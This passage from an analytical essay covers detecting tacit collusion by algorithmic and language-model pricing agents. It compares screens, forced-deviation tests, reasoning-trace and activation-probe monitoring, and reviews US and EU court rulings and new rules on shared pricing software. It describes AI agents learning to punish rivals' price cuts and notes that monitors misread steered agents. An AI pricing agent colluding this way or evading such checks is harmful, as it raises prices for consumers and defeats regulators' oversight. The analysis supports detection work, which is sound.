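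An authority could measure the overlap by running both tests on markets it knows to be competitive, but it would need many of them. In 300 such markets, the screen would raise about 15 false alarms. If the second test also flagged three of those 15 markets, the estimated overlap would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 48 percent.

### The methods compared

The four explanations for a high price are tacit collusion, competitive parallel pricing, learning failure and shared software. The fourth column lists which of these each method can rule out when it gives a clear result.

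| Method | Data needed | Who can obtain it | What it can exclude | Error rate on pricing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market screen | Prices or bids | Anyone, if prices are public; otherwise the platform or regulator | Nothing by itself | Not measured |
| Cost control | Costs, taxes, demand | Firm, regulator; researcher in part | Parallel pricing due to the costs it covers | Not measured |
| Shared-model correlation | Many rounds of paired bids | Platform, regulator; sometimes a researcher | Nothing reliably | Not measured; known only for bidders with a common operator |
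| Conduct test | Prices, sales, and something that shifts markups but not costs | Regulator, platform, researcher | Parallel pricing, if the demand model and instrument are sound | Not measured |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities | Firm, regulator | Parallel pricing, if regret is high at every plausible cost | Not measured; a few simulated examples |
| Forced deviation | Working copies of both agents, estimated demand | Regulator; a firm for its own agent; a researcher in simulations | Learning failure and parallel pricing, if the response is costly and deters a worthwhile cut | Partly: random Q-tables returned to their old prices in 70 percent of trials |
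| Reasoning traces | Instructions, notes, traces | Firm, model provider, regulator | Nothing reliably | No usable rate; judges misread steered agents |
| Activation probe | Model weights and the agent's complete text | Model provider, regulator; anyone who has the logs of an open-weight model | Nothing yet | Not measured |

None of these methods works well for ruling out shared software. Replacing one agent in the sandbox with a different model may help, but only when combined with the stranger-matching check described earlier.

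### What courts want besides parallel prices

Even a perfect detector of tacit collusion would not establish that firms broke the law, because tacit collusion is generally lawful. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, explains that American courts have long permitted it because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices". In a submission to the OECD that Chen cites, the EU accepts that producers may take their competitors' foreseeable conduct into account when they set prices.

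American courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they require more than parallel conduct. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the federal Third Circuit appeals court, lists three kinds of additional evidence, known as plus factors: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two are often weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers, because tacit collusion alone could produce them.

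This creates a problem for the forced-deviation test. A defence lawyer could present its evidence of tacit collusion as proof of lawful interdependence.

### Two rulings on one vendor

Two appeals courts have considered hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests challenging Las Vegas room rates had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software. They argued only that the hotels' separate software licences together raised prices. The court rejected this claim because the licences did not stop the hotels from competing or reduce their incentive to compete. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

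In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case about casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These plaintiffs allege that the software combines each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures with those of its competitors before it recommends a rate. They also allege that the hotels accept 90 percent of the recommendations and that staff need special permission to override them. The court held that these allegations made an agreement plausible. It did not find that the hotels had colluded, and the plaintiffs will face a higher burden at the next stage.

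Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) write in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the rulings arguably conflict. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) instead sees an emerging consensus that algorithmic price-fixing claims can survive if competitors pooled sensitive private data, and otherwise tend to fail. Holland & Knight's reading seems closer to the opinions. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, but the Las Vegas plaintiffs did not allege that it had.

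The Third Circuit also relied on an argument about self-interest. Casino-hotels make much of their money from gambling, so an empty room costs them more than it costs an ordinary hotel. Yet the plaintiffs allege that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell 8 percent while room revenue rose about 22 percent. The court could think of no explanation for keeping rates high except collusion.

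The high rates have at least one other possible explanation. If a hotel's software maximised profit from rooms and ignored gambling income, it would recommend high rates whatever the competitors did. That would be an expensive mistake rather than a conspiracy. The plaintiffs don't have to rule this out at this stage, but an expert could test it later by adding gambling income to the software's objective and seeing whether the recommended rates fall.

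### Testing for an agreement

The rulings suggest a more useful sandbox experiment than forcing a price cut. The investigator changes one hotel's private occupancy figures, keeps all public information the same, and checks whether the rate recommended to another hotel changes. If it does, the software is passing competitively useful information from the first hotel to the second. The investigator would also need to test models trained on pooled data, because private information can affect recommendations through training even if the software doesn't look it up when recommending a rate.

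The result would still not prove that the hotels agreed to anything. The investigator also needs evidence of what each firm knew about the software and its competitors' use of it. Contracts, marketing material and emails are likely to help more than further price tests. If the agents are language models, an instruction such as "do not undercut firms that use this service" could also be evidence of an agreement, whereas "maximise long-run profit" does not suggest one.

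Screens, conduct tests and regret audits mostly measure harm, or show that a firm could have earned more by pricing differently. In a legal case, they may help to establish a plus factor, but they can't show how the firms reached an understanding. Messages, instructions and data flows are more direct evidence of an agreement. A reasoning trace or activation probe could be useful if it reveals an arrangement with a rival, but an agent that merely predicts a price war is showing lawful interdependence. A probe that detects only an instruction to collude is unnecessary if the authority can read the prompt.

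In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi argues that the law should go further and treat the choice of a collusive algorithm as a tacit agreement. Courts have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they could not distinguish it from independent pricing or order a sensible remedy. Sethi thinks both problems can be solved when software sets the prices, since experts can inspect its code or test it in a simulated market, and courts can order firms to stop using features that cause collusion. For software shared by many firms, Sethi proposes checking whether prices rise with the number of users.

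The argument about remedies is persuasive, but the claim that banning such algorithms would generate no error costs is too strong. Random Q-tables can produce what looks like punishment in a simulated market, and shared software may simply be popular where costs are high. A court that relied on either test would sometimes punish firms that were competing.

Most courts and scholars do not currently accept Sethi's view, as Sethi acknowledges. The Federal Trade Commission can instead use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. Its Section 5 claim over Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, survived a motion to dismiss in 2024. But according to Sethi, the court treated the Act as covering such conduct only when there is evidence of anticompetitive intent. That evidence could come from an agent's instructions but probably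 not from its prices.

### New rules for shared algorithms

Recent rules concentrate on software that several competitors use. Chen discusses one example, the Department of Justice's proposed settlement with RealPage. RealPage could not use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor. Because these terms restrict data use, the monitor could check compliance without estimating a competitive rent.

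California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, whether public or private. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes antitrust complaints under state law easier to bring, because plaintiffs do not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. New York's S7882, signed in October 2025, covers only rental housing. It targets landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that analyses data collected from several landlords to recommend rents or lease terms.

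Evidence that firms share an algorithm matters more under these laws than under the Sherman Act. But neither law clearly covers two firms whose separate agents learn to punish each other's price cuts. It is also uncertain whether AB 325 would treat a general-purpose language model as a common pricing algorithm just because two competitors rent it and each gives it the other's public prices. Even if it did, plaintiffs would have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

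The hotels in *Gibson* could reject the software's recommendations, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. A firm that lets an agent post prices without review may come closer to doing that, although it could normally switch the agent off.

### Getting the logs and the model

In the United States, the Department of Justice and the FTC can use civil investigative demands to require documents, including logs and prompts, as well as written answers and testimony before they sue. Private plaintiffs usually have to wait until a court lets their case proceed to discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets them ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information, so they can argue for testing the software itself. The Third Circuit recognised that this is difficult to do earlier, and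 held that the Atlantic City plaintiffs did not have to explain before discovery how proprietary software worked.

European authorities can also demand information and inspect business records in cartel cases. Two newer laws cover software more explicitly, but they are for regulating large digital firms rather than for ordinary cartel cases. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission require access to algorithms and information about testing. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 comes closest to authorising a forced-deviation test, because it lets the competition authority require a firm to perform a specified demonstration or test as part of the authority's digital-markets work.

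Even with legal access, an authority may not get a usable record. A firm can't hand over prompts it has deleted or model weights that belong to its provider, so the authority may need to send separate demands to the firm, the software vendor and the model's developer. This will probably take longer if one of them is abroad.

An authority that finds strong evidence of harm but weak evidence of agreement can still negotiate a consent order, in which a firm accepts restrictions without a trial. Chassang and Ortner describe these orders as an option when the outcome in court is uncertain. For pricing agents, an order could require the firm to keep complete logs, save each model version and allow periodic tests. These conditions would give the authority better evidence if prices stayed high, though they would not force the firm to lower its price.
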